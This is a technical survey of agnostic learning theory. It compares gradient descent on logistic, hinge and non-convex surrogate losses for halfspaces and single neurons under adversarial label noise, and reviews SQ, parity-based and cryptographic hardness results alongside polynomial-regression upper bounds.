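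Gradient descent cannot minimise the error rate directly. A small change in the weights w almost never changes a prediction on the sample, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Practitioners instead minimise a surrogate, usually the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. This loss is convex in w, so gradient descent finds its minimum. The difficulty is bounding how many mistakes the minimiser makes.

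Every mistake adds the same amount to the error rate, but its logistic loss grows roughly in proportion to |w·x|, so wrong labels on distant inputs can dominate the average loss. Suppose that 99% of the inputs are 0.01 with label +1, and 1% are 10 with label −1. Any positive w has an error rate of 1%. But the slope of the average logistic loss at w = 0 is −E[yx]/2, or about 0.045, which is positive, so the minimiser is negative and gets 99% of the inputs wrong. Every proof that gradient descent on this loss reaches a low error rate therefore restricts the inputs.

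### Soft margins and the square-root bound

Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for the logistic loss with arbitrary labels. Their condition concerns the inputs near the boundary of the best halfspace. A soft margin function φ is any function for which

P(|v·x| ≤ γ) ≤ φ(γ) for every γ between 0 and 1.

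If the density of v·x is at most U, we can take φ(γ) = 2Uγ. Isotropic log-concave inputs satisfy this with U = 1. If no input lies within γ₀ of the boundary, the distribution has a hard margin and φ is zero below γ₀.

Gradient descent on a convex loss gets close to the risk of any comparison vector of bounded length, so it is enough to find one such vector with low risk. Frei and colleagues use V·v, where v is the unit vector in the best halfspace's direction and V is the chosen length, and split its logistic loss into three parts. Let B be the largest input length.

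- The points that v misclassifies have probability OPT and a loss of at most 1 + VB each.
- The points that v classifies correctly but that lie within γ of the boundary have probability at most φ(γ) and a loss below 1.
- All other points have a loss of at most ln(1 + e^(−Vγ)).

The total is at most

(1 + VB)·OPT + φ(γ) + ln(1 + e^(−Vγ)).

A long vector makes the last term small but increases the loss from the wrong labels. With V = ln(1/OPT)/γ, the last term is at most OPT and the loss from the wrong labels is about (B/γ)·OPT·ln(1/OPT). Shrinking γ increases this loss but decreases φ(γ) = 2Uγ. At γ = √OPT, both are of order √OPT up to the logarithm. Each mistake has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so dividing the total by ln 2 bounds the error rate.

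For bounded inputs, the guarantee is Õ(√OPT) + ε, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Reaching it takes about 1/(OPT·ε²) examples and 1/(OPT·ε) steps. The same bound holds for sub-exponential inputs, whose tails shrink at least exponentially, if SGD uses a fresh example at each step. With a hard margin γ₀, γ need not shrink and the bound becomes Õ(OPT/γ₀). Frei and colleagues note that the factor 1/γ₀ is unavoidable for convex surrogates.

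Ignoring constants, at OPT = 1% a bound of order OPT is 1% and a bound of order √OPT is 10%, or 100 versus 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 fresh inputs. The constants make the actual bound much weaker. If inputs have length at most 1 and U = 1, the bound on the error is 77% even with the best choice of γ and V, while random guessing has an error of 50%.

### A logistic minimiser with error of order √OPT

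Better analysis cannot remove the square root in general. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, constructed a distribution in the plane on which the exact minimiser of the logistic risk has an error rate of at least √OPT/(60π), for any OPT up to 1%. The best halfspace predicts the sign of x₁, and the inputs have four parts:

- More than half of the probability is spread evenly over the unit disc, with correct labels.
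- Two strips of width √OPT run along the vertical axis, one up from the origin on the right side and one down from it on the left. Their labels are correct too.
- Two small squares with total probability OPT, at the lower right and upper left, have wrong labels.
- Two squares on the horizontal axis, with correct labels, make the variance equal in both directions.

The loss on wrongly labelled points grows with the length of w, which limits that length. When the length is of order 1/√OPT, points within about √OPT of the boundary still have a substantial loss even though w classifies them correctly. The strips lie in this region, with their positive points all above the origin and their negative points all below it, so tilting w upwards lowers their loss. The strips have probability 2√OPT, so they pull w upwards with a strength of order √OPT. (The published sketch gives 1/√OPT, which is more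 than the strips' probability allows.) The disc pulls w back in proportion to the tilt, and the two pulls balance at an angle of order √OPT.

The constant in the lower bound is so small that the bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. The bound therefore settles how the error scales, but it doesn't give a practical estimate when OPT is 1%.

One inequality explains when the problem arises. Let r be the length of the minimiser w and θ its angle to v. The vector r·v cannot have a lower logistic risk than w, and this gives, for some constant c,

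c·r·θ² ≤ B·r·θ·OPT + A.

The left side is the increase in the loss from tilting, and the first term on the right is the most that tilting can reduce the loss on wrongly labeled points. A is the change in the loss that remains on correctly classified points near the boundary. In general A can be of order 1/r, which allows θ to be of order 1/r, or √OPT. If the density of the inputs in every plane changes smoothly with the angle, A is only of order θ/r. Then θ is at most of order OPT + 1/r², which is again of order OPT.

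Ji and colleagues call this condition radial Lipschitzness. Under it, projected gradient descent, which keeps w inside a ball of radius 1/√ε, reaches an error rate of O(OPT + ε) on bounded inputs with about 1/ε⁴ examples. Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition perfectly because their density does not depend on the angle. On Gaussian inputs, the minimiser of the logistic loss has an error rate of O(OPT·ln(1/OPT)).

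### A second descent with the hinge loss

Ji and colleagues also removed the smoothness condition by adding a second convex step. This step uses the hinge loss in the form max(−z, 0), which is zero on every correctly classified point, so the term A vanishes. But w = 0 also has zero hinge loss, so plain minimisation would return it.

The logistic solution avoids this. Its direction u is within about √(OPT + ε) of v, and the second step searches only among vectors with w·u ≥ 1. This set contains a multiple of v whose length is at most about 1 + OPT + ε. The hinge loss of v is of order OPT, so the restriction changes the comparison by only about (OPT + ε)², which is small enough for the second step to reduce the angle to order OPT + ε.

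SGD on this loss changes w only when it misclassifies an example, as in the perceptron algorithm. The best iterate has an expected error rate of O(OPT + ε) on bounded inputs and O(OPT·ln(1/OPT) + ε) on sub-exponential ones. The sub-exponential case needs about d/ε² examples. Whether a small, fixed number of convex steps can also remove the logarithm was left open.

### Non-convex surrogates

A bounded loss limits what a distant wrong label can do, but the only bounded convex functions on the whole line are constant. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, therefore gave up convexity and minimised the average of

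1/(1 + exp(y(w·x)/(σ‖w‖))).

This loss is a smoothed count of mistakes, and each point adds at most 1 to it. The gradient comes mainly from points within about σ of the current boundary.

The width σ has to be chosen according to OPT. The band around the boundary has probability of order σ, so if σ is much smaller than OPT, an adversary can flip every label in the band. If σ is large, the method cannot detect a small angle between w and v. Correct labels pull w towards v with at least constant strength whenever this angle exceeds a constant multiple of σ, and wrong labels change that pull by at most a constant multiple of √(OPT/σ). So when σ is a large enough constant multiple of OPT, every point where the gradient nearly vanishes is within O(OPT) of v or −v.

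OPT is unknown, so the learner tries a range of values for σ and keeps the candidate that does best on fresh data. Its error is O(OPT) + ε with about d/ε⁴ examples, for isotropic log-concave inputs and many heavy-tailed ones. The constant in the proof is so large that, for Gaussian inputs, the printed lemma guarantees error below 50% only if OPT is below about one in four billion.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no convex surrogate can match this order. They constructed a single noisy distribution with Gaussian inputs on which minimising any convex, non-decreasing loss of −y(w·x) gives an error rate of at least order OPT·√(ln(1/OPT)). Labels are flipped only far from the origin, and a wedge is left unchanged so that the flips pull the minimiser to one side. These distant flips have a large effect because a convex loss weights each mistake by at least its distance. In the plane,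 the farthest 1% of Gaussian points are more than 3 units from the origin, while the average distance is about 1.25. For regression with a ReLU, by contrast, a convex surrogate reaches O(OPT) on Gaussian inputs.

| Order of the error rate, constants left out | Where it holds | OPT = 1% | OPT = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | upper bound for the non-convex surrogate, log-concave inputs | 1% | 0.01% |
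| OPT·√(ln(1/OPT)) | lower bound for the worst case of every convex surrogate, Gaussian inputs | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| OPT·ln(1/OPT) | upper bound for the logistic minimiser, Gaussian inputs | 4.6% | 0.09% |
| √OPT | upper and lower bound for the logistic minimiser, bounded inputs without the smoothness condition | 10% | 1% |

### Offsets and the additive guarantee

A halfspace with an offset predicts the sign of w·x + b, so one class can be rare. *Learning General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise via Online Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) handles this case for Gaussian inputs by running online gradient descent on a sequence of non-convex surrogate losses. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm achieves error O(OPT) + ε for all log-concave input distributions.

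Zheng's algorithm finds a region where both classes are common and runs SGD on the 2020 sigmoid surrogate there. The fraction of wrong labels can be higher in this region than in the full data. If OPT is 0.1% and the region holds 2% of the inputs, up to 5% of its labels can be wrong. A learner with factor C may then err on 5C% of the region, which is 0.1C% of all inputs. The main geometric result shows that if the learned and best halfspaces disagree on a small fraction of the region, their disagreement over the whole space is at most a constant times the rare class's probability times that fraction.

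Removing the constant factor takes far more computation. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches OPT + ε in time d^(O(1/ε²)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε^2.5)), where the best earlier proper learner needed d^(O(1/ε⁴)). For ε = 0.1, the exponent of d is still on the order of 100. The algorithm minimises a regularised logistic loss over polynomials of degree about 1/ε², uses the result to find a few important directions, and searches among halfspaces in those directions. The slope of the logistic loss is bounded, so the polynomial only needs to approximate the halfspace in average absolute error. The squared loss used earlier required degree 1/ε⁴.

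With more than two classes, even getting within a constant factor of the optimal error takes many examples. According to *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), the only earlier algorithm with error O(OPT) + ε for k classes on Gaussian inputs needs d·2^(poly(k/ε)) examples.

### Networks of any width against the best halfspace

The soft-margin argument extends to neural networks. *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2021) analyzes a two-layer leaky-ReLU network without biases. SGD trains the hidden weights on the logistic loss, using a fresh example at each step, while the output weights stay at ±1/√m. The guarantees hold for any width m and any initial hidden weights. For sub-exponential inputs whose projections have bounded density, some iterate has an expected error rate of Õ(√OPT). With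 a hard margin γ₀, the bound is Õ(OPT/γ₀).

The proof compares the hidden weights with a reference network in which every neuron points along v or −v, according to the sign of its output weight. The slope of a leaky ReLU is at least some α > 0, so every neuron responds to every example. As long as the error is large, the inner product between the trained weights and the reference grows in proportion to the number of steps T. The inner product cannot exceed the length of the trained weights, which grows only like √T, so the error must become small. For isotropic inputs and initial weights of moderate size, this takes at most on the order of d/OPT³ steps. The final bound contains a factor 4/α, which is 40 for α = 0.1.

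None of these quantities depends on m, although a network with about T/d neurons or more has weights that fit any labelling of T examples. SGD provably reaches a network that generalises at some step during training. In this theorem, SGD uses each example only once, so it cannot memorise a wrong label by training on it repeatedly. Frei and colleagues also trained networks for 100 passes over the data and found almost the same accuracy.

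Linear classifiers can also memorise wrong labels when d is larger than the number of examples. If gradient descent on the logistic loss then runs indefinitely, it converges in direction to a classifier that fits every training label. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, if a logistic model generates the labels, stopping earlier brings the error rate to the best possible as the number of examples grows. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, allow random label flips that break the logistic model. They avoid the square root that usually comes from converting logistic risk into error rate, and show that fitting every label can require exponentially more examples than stopping early. Both results assume random noise, so neither covers labels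 corrupted by an adversary.

### What the best halfspace leaves out

The comparison class of the any-width theorem contains only halfspaces through the origin. It excludes halfspaces with an offset, curved boundaries and every other function the network can compute. If x is Gaussian and the label is the sign of x₁ − 1, a halfspace with an offset makes no mistakes, but OPT is 34%, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

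Curved or multi-part boundaries can matter as much. In one experiment, Frei and colleagues drew inputs from two Gaussian clusters centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), flipped every label in a central band, and flipped 10% of the labels elsewhere at random. With the band they chose, the best halfspace has an error rate of 25%, while the best classifier of any kind has an error rate of about 8.3% because it can label the band correctly. The trained network learned an almost straight boundary and had an error rate close to 25%. The theorem would not rule out this result even for a much wider network.

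*Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021) proves that the error rate of wide two-layer ReLU networks converges to that of the best classifier of any kind as the number of examples grows. Ji and colleagues point out that the required width may be exponentially large in the worst case. They leave open whether a network of reasonable width can always reach an error rate of O(OPT), even when OPT is only the error rate of the best halfspace.

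## Hardness proofs for efficient algorithms in general

On Gaussian inputs, the efficient algorithms described so far achieve error within a constant factor of the best single ReLU's, but none reaches OPT + ε in polynomial time. Hardness proofs indicate that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach it. Some of these proofs cover all efficient algorithms but rely on an unproven assumption about a well-studied problem. Others need no such assumption but apply only to statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which access the data through approximate averages.

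### Finding a hidden parity with a ReLU learner

Goel and colleagues' 2019 paper, which proved the OPT^(2/3) guarantee, also gave the first evidence that no efficient algorithm achieves OPT + ε for a ReLU on Gaussian inputs. The argument starts from the problem of learning sparse parities with noise. Each input consists of d random ±1 coordinates, and each label is the product of k hidden coordinates, with its sign flipped with probability η. The task is to find the k coordinates. Trying every set of k coordinates takes about d^k steps, and the best known algorithm takes about d^(0.8k) when η is constant. The argument assumes that every algorithm needs d^(Ω(k)) steps, meaning d raised to at least a constant multiple of k.

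A fast agnostic learner for ReLUs would violate this assumption, because one could use it as follows:

1. Multiply every input coordinate by the absolute value of a fresh Gaussian number. The inputs become standard Gaussian and keep their signs, so the label is still the noisy product of k signs. Replace the labels −1 and +1 by 0 and 1.
2. Delete coordinate j from every input and run the ReLU learner on what remains.
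3. Estimate the risk of the learner's output on held-out data, and repeat for every j.

If j is one of the hidden coordinates, the labels are independent of the remaining inputs. A ReLU with weights w then has risk ‖w‖²/2 − ‖w‖/√(2π) + 1/2, which is never below 1/2 − 1/(4π), or about 0.420. If j is not hidden, the remaining inputs still contain the whole parity, and some ReLU has a lower risk. For k = 2 and no noise, a ReLU with equal weights on the two hidden coordinates reaches a risk of 0.355. A risk clearly below 0.420 therefore means that coordinate j is not hidden.

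The advantage of the best ReLU shrinks exponentially with k. The proof's lower bound on it roughly halves with each additional hidden coordinate, so the learner must reach an ε of about 2^(−O(k)) to detect the advantage. For a given ε, the reduction works with k up to a constant multiple of log(1/ε). Under the parity assumption, agnostic learning of a ReLU therefore takes time d^(Ω(log(1/ε))).

Trying every set of k coordinates solves these parity instances in time d^(O(log(1/ε))), so they cannot rule out an algorithm with that running time. The reduction also applies only to learners that must output a ReLU without a bias. An improper learner could satisfy its guarantee by returning the constant function 1/2, which has risk 0.25 on these labels, lower than any such ReLU, but gives no information about the hidden coordinates.

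### Labels that hide a direction from low-degree averages

Two independent papers from June 2020 raised the exponent of d in the lower bound from log(1/ε) to a power of 1/ε, for SQ algorithms that may output any function. *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis, 2020) constructs labels that depend on a hidden direction v but have the same low-degree averages as coin flips.

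For example, let x be Gaussian, and let y be +1 if |v·x| lies between 0.509 and 1.595, and −1 otherwise. The cut-offs are chosen so that y and y(v·x)² average to zero, and y(v·x) and y(v·x)³ average to zero by symmetry. The components of x orthogonal to v are independent of both v·x and y. So for every choice of v, the average of y times any polynomial in x of degree 3 or less is zero.

Averages of degree 4 depend on v, but only weakly. If d = 100 and every entry of v is 0.1, the average of the product of y and four different coordinates is about −0.00016. It takes about 40 million examples for the sampling error of one such average to fall to that size.

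A ReLU still has lower risk than the zero function on these labels. The average of y·σ(v·x) is 0.078, so a ReLU with weights 0.157·v has risk 0.988, compared with 1 for the zero function. A learner that reaches OPT + 0.006 must therefore return a function h with risk of at most 0.994. The average of h(x)·y must then be at least 0.003, so h contains information about v that no average of degree 3 or less could have supplied.

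For smaller ε, the labels must have zero correlation with every polynomial up to a higher degree k, so that these correlations give no information about v. Diakonikolas and colleagues started from the function (σ(z) − p(z))/φ(z) on the interval from −1 to 1. Here φ is the Gaussian density and p is the polynomial of degree k closest to the ReLU in mean square on that interval. Dividing by φ cancels the Gaussian weighting, so the Gaussian average of this function times any polynomial of degree k or less is zero. Its average against the ReLU is positive because no polynomial reproduces the kink at 0. Rescaling and rounding then turn it into a ±1 function of z with a number of sign changes proportional to k.

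The last step is to count the possible hidden directions. In d dimensions, there are sets of almost perpendicular unit vectors whose size is exponential in a power of d. For two such vectors u and v, the correlation between the two label patterns is at most about |u·v|^(k+1), because only their components above degree k remain. With d = 10,000 and k = 5, |u·v| is typically 0.01, so the correlation is about 10⁻¹². Each query can therefore test only a few candidate directions. An SQ algorithm needs d^(Ω(k)) queries, or queries accurate to within d^(−Ω(k)), to find a function with any noticeable correlation with the labels.

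The ReLU's advantage over the zero function falls only as a power of k, so k can grow as a power of 1/ε, which gives the bound d^(poly(1/ε)). In this first proof, the estimate for the average of y·σ(v·x) is of order 1/k²⁰, so k can grow only like (1/ε)^(1/40), which is 1.12 at ε = 0.01. Later work found much larger exponents.

The agnostic setting allows any labels, so the construction uses ±1 labels in a regression problem. With these labels, any query q(x, y) equals a function of x plus y times another function of x. Correlational queries are therefore as powerful as general ones, and the bound holds for all SQ algorithms.

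These hard cases do not rule out constant-factor guarantees, because OPT is close to the mean squared label. In the example above, the zero function achieves 1.013·OPT. The hard cases do limit guarantees of (1 + δ)·OPT + ε with a very small δ. OPT is at most 1 on these labels, so such a guarantee implies a risk of at most OPT + δ + ε, and the same lower bound applies with δ + ε in place of ε. The exponent in the improper (1 + δ) scheme for ReLUs, about 1/δ³, can be improved, but for SQ algorithms it must therefore grow as some power of 1/δ.

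### Learning a network by repeated calls to a one-neuron learner

In *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*, Goel, Gollakota and Klivans (2020) proved a similar bound without constructing hard labels for a single neuron. They showed that an agnostic learner for a single neuron could serve as a subroutine for learning networks of the form tanh(a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x)), which earlier work had proved hard for SQ algorithms to learn.

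The labels are random signs whose mean at each x is the output of the network. The procedure maintains a function f and repeats three operations:

- It computes the residual y − tanh(f(x)) on the data.
- It passes the residuals to the one-neuron learner as labels, and the learner returns a function h that correlates with them almost as well as the best neuron does.
- It replaces f by (1 − γ)f + γh, where γ is 2/(t + 2) in round t.

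This procedure runs gradient descent on a function f instead of on weights. The residual is the negative gradient of the convex surrogate loss behind GLMtron, with tanh as the activation. After on the order of 1/ε rounds, the surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum, and tanh(f) is within mean squared distance 2ε of the true network. The one-neuron learner must be agnostic even though a network generated the data, because the residuals it receives as labels need not resemble the output of any single neuron.

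The hard networks with k ReLUs have outputs whose root-mean-square size is at least of order 1/k⁶, so learning one requires √(2ε) to be smaller than that. This allows k to be as large as a constant multiple of ε^(−1/12). To learn such a network, an SQ algorithm needs either at least 2^(d^c) queries, for some constant c > 0, or queries with tolerance below d^(−Θ(k)). The procedure calls the one-neuron learner only about 1/ε times, so that learner must itself meet nearly the same requirement.

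The reduction also works for other activations. For a sigmoid with weights of length 1, the required tolerance is d^(−Θ(log²(1/ε))), and for every activation that is not a polynomial the complexity grows faster than any fixed power of d. The reduction's accuracy requirement is on the correlation between h and the labels. Goel and colleagues show that for ReLUs this is equivalent to a requirement on the squared loss, provided the learner must return a function that is not close to zero.

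### A version based on cryptography

Bounds for SQ algorithms do not cover methods that work with individual examples, such as solving linear equations to find a noiseless parity. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, extended the hardness to all algorithms, under an assumption about Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which many encryption schemes rely. In LWE, one receives random vectors xᵢ of integers modulo q, each with a number yᵢ, and must decide whether the yᵢ are random too or equal xᵢ·s plus a little noise for some secret vector s. They assume that this takes nearly exponential time in the dimension.

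The hard labels form stripes. For a Gaussian input x, y is +1 if s·x rounded down is even and −1 if it is odd. If ‖s‖ = 3, the halfspace sign(s·x) predicts 56.7% of these labels correctly, but the average of y times the component of x along s is only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A halfspace learner that reached OPT + 0.03 would have an error rate of at most 46.3% on the stripes, while every classifier has an error rate of 50% on coin-flip labels. Such a learner could therefore distinguish stripes from coin flips, which Diakonikolas and colleagues proved is as hard as LWE.

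A ReLU with a suitable threshold also correlates with the stripes, by an amount of order 1/‖s‖². The resulting lower bound on running time is d^(Ω(1/(ε·log²d)^α)) for every α below 1/2, until this reaches nearly 2^d. It applies only when ε is below 1/(log d)^(2+c) for some c > 0, and at d = 1,000, 1/(ln d)² is about 0.02. For an ε that stays fixed as d grows, the evidence against algorithms whose running time is a polynomial of fixed degree still comes from the SQ bounds.

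### Polynomial regression and the exponent of d

The best known way to reach OPT + ε is polynomial regression. The algorithm computes all products of input coordinates up to degree m, about d^m of them, and fits a linear function of these products to the labels. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the labels. Let g be the best ReLU, with mean squared error OPT, and let p be a polynomial whose root-mean-square distance from g is δ. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square error of p on the labels is at most OPT^(1/2) + δ. Regression finds a polynomial at least as good as p, up to sampling error.

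The computation needed depends on how well polynomials approximate the comparison class. For Gaussian inputs and a ReLU with a weight vector of length 1, the best quadratic has a root-mean-square error of 0.106, and the best polynomial of degree 4 has an error of 0.068. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires a degree of about 56. With input dimension d = 100, a polynomial of degree 4 has 4.6 million coefficients, and one of degree 56 has about 10⁴³.

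*The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) proves that SQ algorithms cannot do much better than polynomial regression. The proof uses linear programming duality instead of the hand-built labels of 2020. Among label functions with values between −1 and 1 that have zero correlation with every polynomial of degree at most m, the largest correlation with a function f equals the smallest mean absolute error with which a polynomial of degree at most m approximates f. So if low-degree polynomials approximate f poorly, an adversary can choose labels that correlate with f but not with any low-degree polynomial. In the earlier example, 0.078 is both the correlation between the labels and the ReLU and the smallest mean absolute error of any cubic approximation to the ReLU.

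For classifiers, this lower bound is tight up to constant factors in the exponent. Regression with the absolute error, followed by a threshold, reaches an error rate of OPT + ε, and its running time depends on the same mean absolute error as the lower bound. Using the squared error would give only O(OPT) + ε.

For real-valued classes, polynomial regression on the squared loss needs a polynomial that is close in root mean square, which takes a higher degree than closeness in mean absolute error. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the higher degree is necessary for correlational algorithms, which include gradient descent on the squared loss, but their bound for general statistical query (SQ) algorithms uses the lower degree. Squared-loss polynomial regression is therefore close to optimal among correlational algorithms but may not be among all SQ algorithms.

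Each table entry is a degree m, meaning a complexity of about d^m. Constants are left out. For neurons, ε is an excess in root-mean-square error, so if OPT is near 1, the excess in mean squared error is about 2ε.

| Comparison class, Gaussian inputs | Degree that suffices | Lower bound, correlational algorithms | Lower bound, all SQ algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1/ε^(4/3) | 1/ε^(4/3) | 1/ε |
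| Sigmoid | log²(1/ε) | log²(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Halfspace | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Sign of a polynomial of degree r | r²/ε², times a logarithm | r²/ε² | r²/ε² |
| Intersection of k halfspaces | log(k)/ε², times a logarithm | √(log k)/ε, up to logarithms | √(log k)/ε, up to logarithms |

*Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, 2026) proves that the degrees in the two bottom rows suffice. It improves the 1/ε⁴ in a general bound from 2008 to 1/ε². It measures a classifier's complexity by the Gaussian surface area Γ of the region where the classifier outputs +1. Γ is the rate at which the region gains Gaussian probability as its boundary moves outwards. A halfspace has Γ of at most about 0.4, and an intersection of k halfspaces has Γ of order √(log k).

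The proof blurs the classifier by averaging it over slightly perturbed inputs, then drops all terms above degree m. Blurring changes the classifier only near the boundary, so it adds an error proportional to Γ. It also multiplies the degree-j part of the function by ρ^j for some ρ below 1, so dropping the higher-degree terms adds an error of at most ρ^(m+1). Balancing the two errors gives m of about 16πΓ²·ln(2/ε)/ε². For a halfspace through the origin and ε = 0.1, m is about 2,400, so the optimal exponent is still far too large to be practical.

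### Several hidden directions

Functions that depend on a few directions of the input are harder to learn than a single neuron, and the complexity of recent algorithms for them depends differently on d and ε. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for classifiers of this type with error (1 + c)·OPT + ε, a weaker guarantee than OPT + ε. With this guarantee, the exponent of d depends on c but not on ε. For an arbitrary Boolean function of k halfspaces, the exponent is k⁵/c⁴ up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier exponent was exponential in (k/c)⁴. For fixed k and c, the remaining factor in the complexity grows slightly faster than any power of 1/ε.

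The algorithm divides the input space into cells that are thin in a few directions and unrestricted in all others. Inside each cell, the coordinates along the thin directions hardly vary, so the target is close to a function of the unrestricted coordinates. Along those coordinates, the inputs have nearly the same low-degree moments as a Gaussian, so low-degree polynomials work inside each cell even if the overall input distribution is not Gaussian. This holds whenever events with a tiny probability under a Gaussian also have a small probability under the actual distribution, for example when the actual distribution is a Gaussian with a moderately shifted mean.

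Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove an SQ lower bound for this weaker guarantee of (1+c)·OPT. For one halfspace, the exponent of d must be of order 1/c², which their algorithm matches up to a constant factor. Relaxing the target from OPT to 1.1·OPT therefore still leaves an exponent of order 100, while the O(OPT) guarantees, whose constant is larger and unspecified, need only a small fixed power of d.

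*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for learning real-valued functions of K directions with complexity d^(O(m))·2^(poly(K/ε)). The algorithm finds the hidden directions one after another. At each stage, it selects examples whose labels fall in a narrow range and whose inputs are close together along the directions found so far, then checks whether the moments of these inputs, up to degree m, differ from Gaussian moments in some new direction. Once it has enough directions, it fits the function by brute force in the low-dimensional space they span.

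The risk is at most τ + OPT + ε, where τ is the error that remains when the directions found so far explain almost everything and no moment of degree m or less reveals another. A matching statistical query (SQ) lower bound shows that SQ algorithms need d^(Ω(m)) complexity if the labels can depend on a direction that no such moment reveals. The required m therefore depends on how much label noise the theorem must tolerate. The labels constructed for a single ReLU are so noisy that m must grow with 1/ε.

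### Arbitrary inputs

Without an assumption on the inputs, efficient algorithms appear unable to get within even a constant factor of the optimal error. The evidence for ReLUs and sigmoids is a 2022 hardness result by Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren, which also limits how much the bounded-data theorem can be improved.

Weakening the adversary does not help much. Under Massart noise, an adversary can corrupt each label only with probability at most η < 1/2, independently of the other labels. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) proves that, with arbitrary inputs, no efficient SQ algorithm approximates the optimal error within any constant factor, for the ReLU and a broad class of other activations. An efficient algorithm for ReLU regression with Massart noise exists if the inputs are not too concentrated. The constant-factor proofs for adversarial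 noise needed a similar condition.

Classification is even harder, since with arbitrary inputs and labels it is computationally hard to find a classifier even slightly better than random guessing, including when the classifier is compared only with halfspaces. The boundary between easy and hard input distributions is not settled. In 2021, no polynomial-time algorithm was known to reach error O(OPT) + ε for halfspaces on any discrete distribution. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) has since given an efficient learner for inputs whose coordinates are ±1.

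Getting within a constant factor of the best possible error can be hard for gradient methods even when the inputs are Gaussian. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* shows that efficient correlational algorithms cannot achieve this when the ReLU can have an arbitrary bias.

### Limits when a network fits every label

Some problems are hard for restricted algorithms even when OPT = 0. Noiseless parities are the standard example for SQ algorithms, but they are defined on ±1 inputs, and for some years one could attribute their hardness to these artificial inputs. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, found targets that are also hard among ordinary small networks with Gaussian inputs.

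Each of their target networks uses k of the d input coordinates and has m = 2^k neurons, one for each pattern w of k signs. The neuron for w computes σ(w·x_S/√k), where x_S contains the chosen coordinates of the input x, and its output weight is the product of the signs in w. Flipping the sign of any one chosen coordinate swaps the values of neurons in pairs with opposite output weights, so the network's output changes sign.

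This symmetry makes any two targets in the family uncorrelated. If S contains a coordinate that S′ does not, flipping that coordinate changes the sign of one target and leaves the other unchanged. The average of their product therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. With d = 100 and m = 16 neurons, there are 3.9 million such targets. In general there are about d^(log₂ m), and any one correlational query can have a large answer for only a few of them.

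Gradient descent on the squared loss, with gradients of polynomial accuracy, therefore cannot learn these networks in polynomial time as d and m grow together, whatever the size and architecture of the trained network. The earlier lower bound of Vempala and Wilmes has the same structure, but its targets are high-degree polynomials with very long descriptions. When the labels are random signs whose mean is the target network's output passed through a function such as tanh, the bound for these networks extends to every SQ algorithm and to any loss that is efficient to compute.

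The restriction to correlational queries matters when the labels are exact real values. The 2025 multi-index algorithm conditions on the value of the label, which no correlational query can do. Suppose the exact labels come from a ReLU network without biases that depends on K directions, changes at a rate of at most L and has a mean squared output of 1. The algorithm then needs about d²·2^(O(K³L²/ε²)) examples. The power of d is 2 whatever the size of the network, but the other factor is enormous. Its exponent is at least 800 before constants when K = 2, L = 1 and ε = 0.1.

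These bounds also do not apply to SGD on individual examples. Goel and colleagues cite a proof that SGD on a suitably designed network can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. An unconditional lower bound for SGD on arbitrary networks would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

### Why smooth networks with bounded weights escape

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary labels and a comparison class of sigmoids with weights of length 1, SGD on a wide network reaches OPT + ε using resources polynomial in 1/ε. Goel, Gollakota and Klivans proved that, on Gaussian inputs, achieving the same guarantee for a sigmoid with weights of length 1 requires resources that grow faster than any fixed power of d. The two theorems are compatible because the first assumes inputs of length 1, while Gaussian inputs have length about √d.

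Suppose we divide d-dimensional Gaussian inputs by √d. For a unit vector v, v·x then typically has size 1/√d, or 0.01 if d = 10,000, so the term of degree q in the power series of a smooth activation contributes only about d^(−q/2). Terms up to degree q = 2·log(1/ε)/log(d) are enough for an accuracy of ε. For example, a quadratic polynomial is enough when d = 10,000 and ε = 0.0001. There are about d^q products of coordinates up to degree q, and d^q = 1/ε², so this count depends on the accuracy but not on the dimension.

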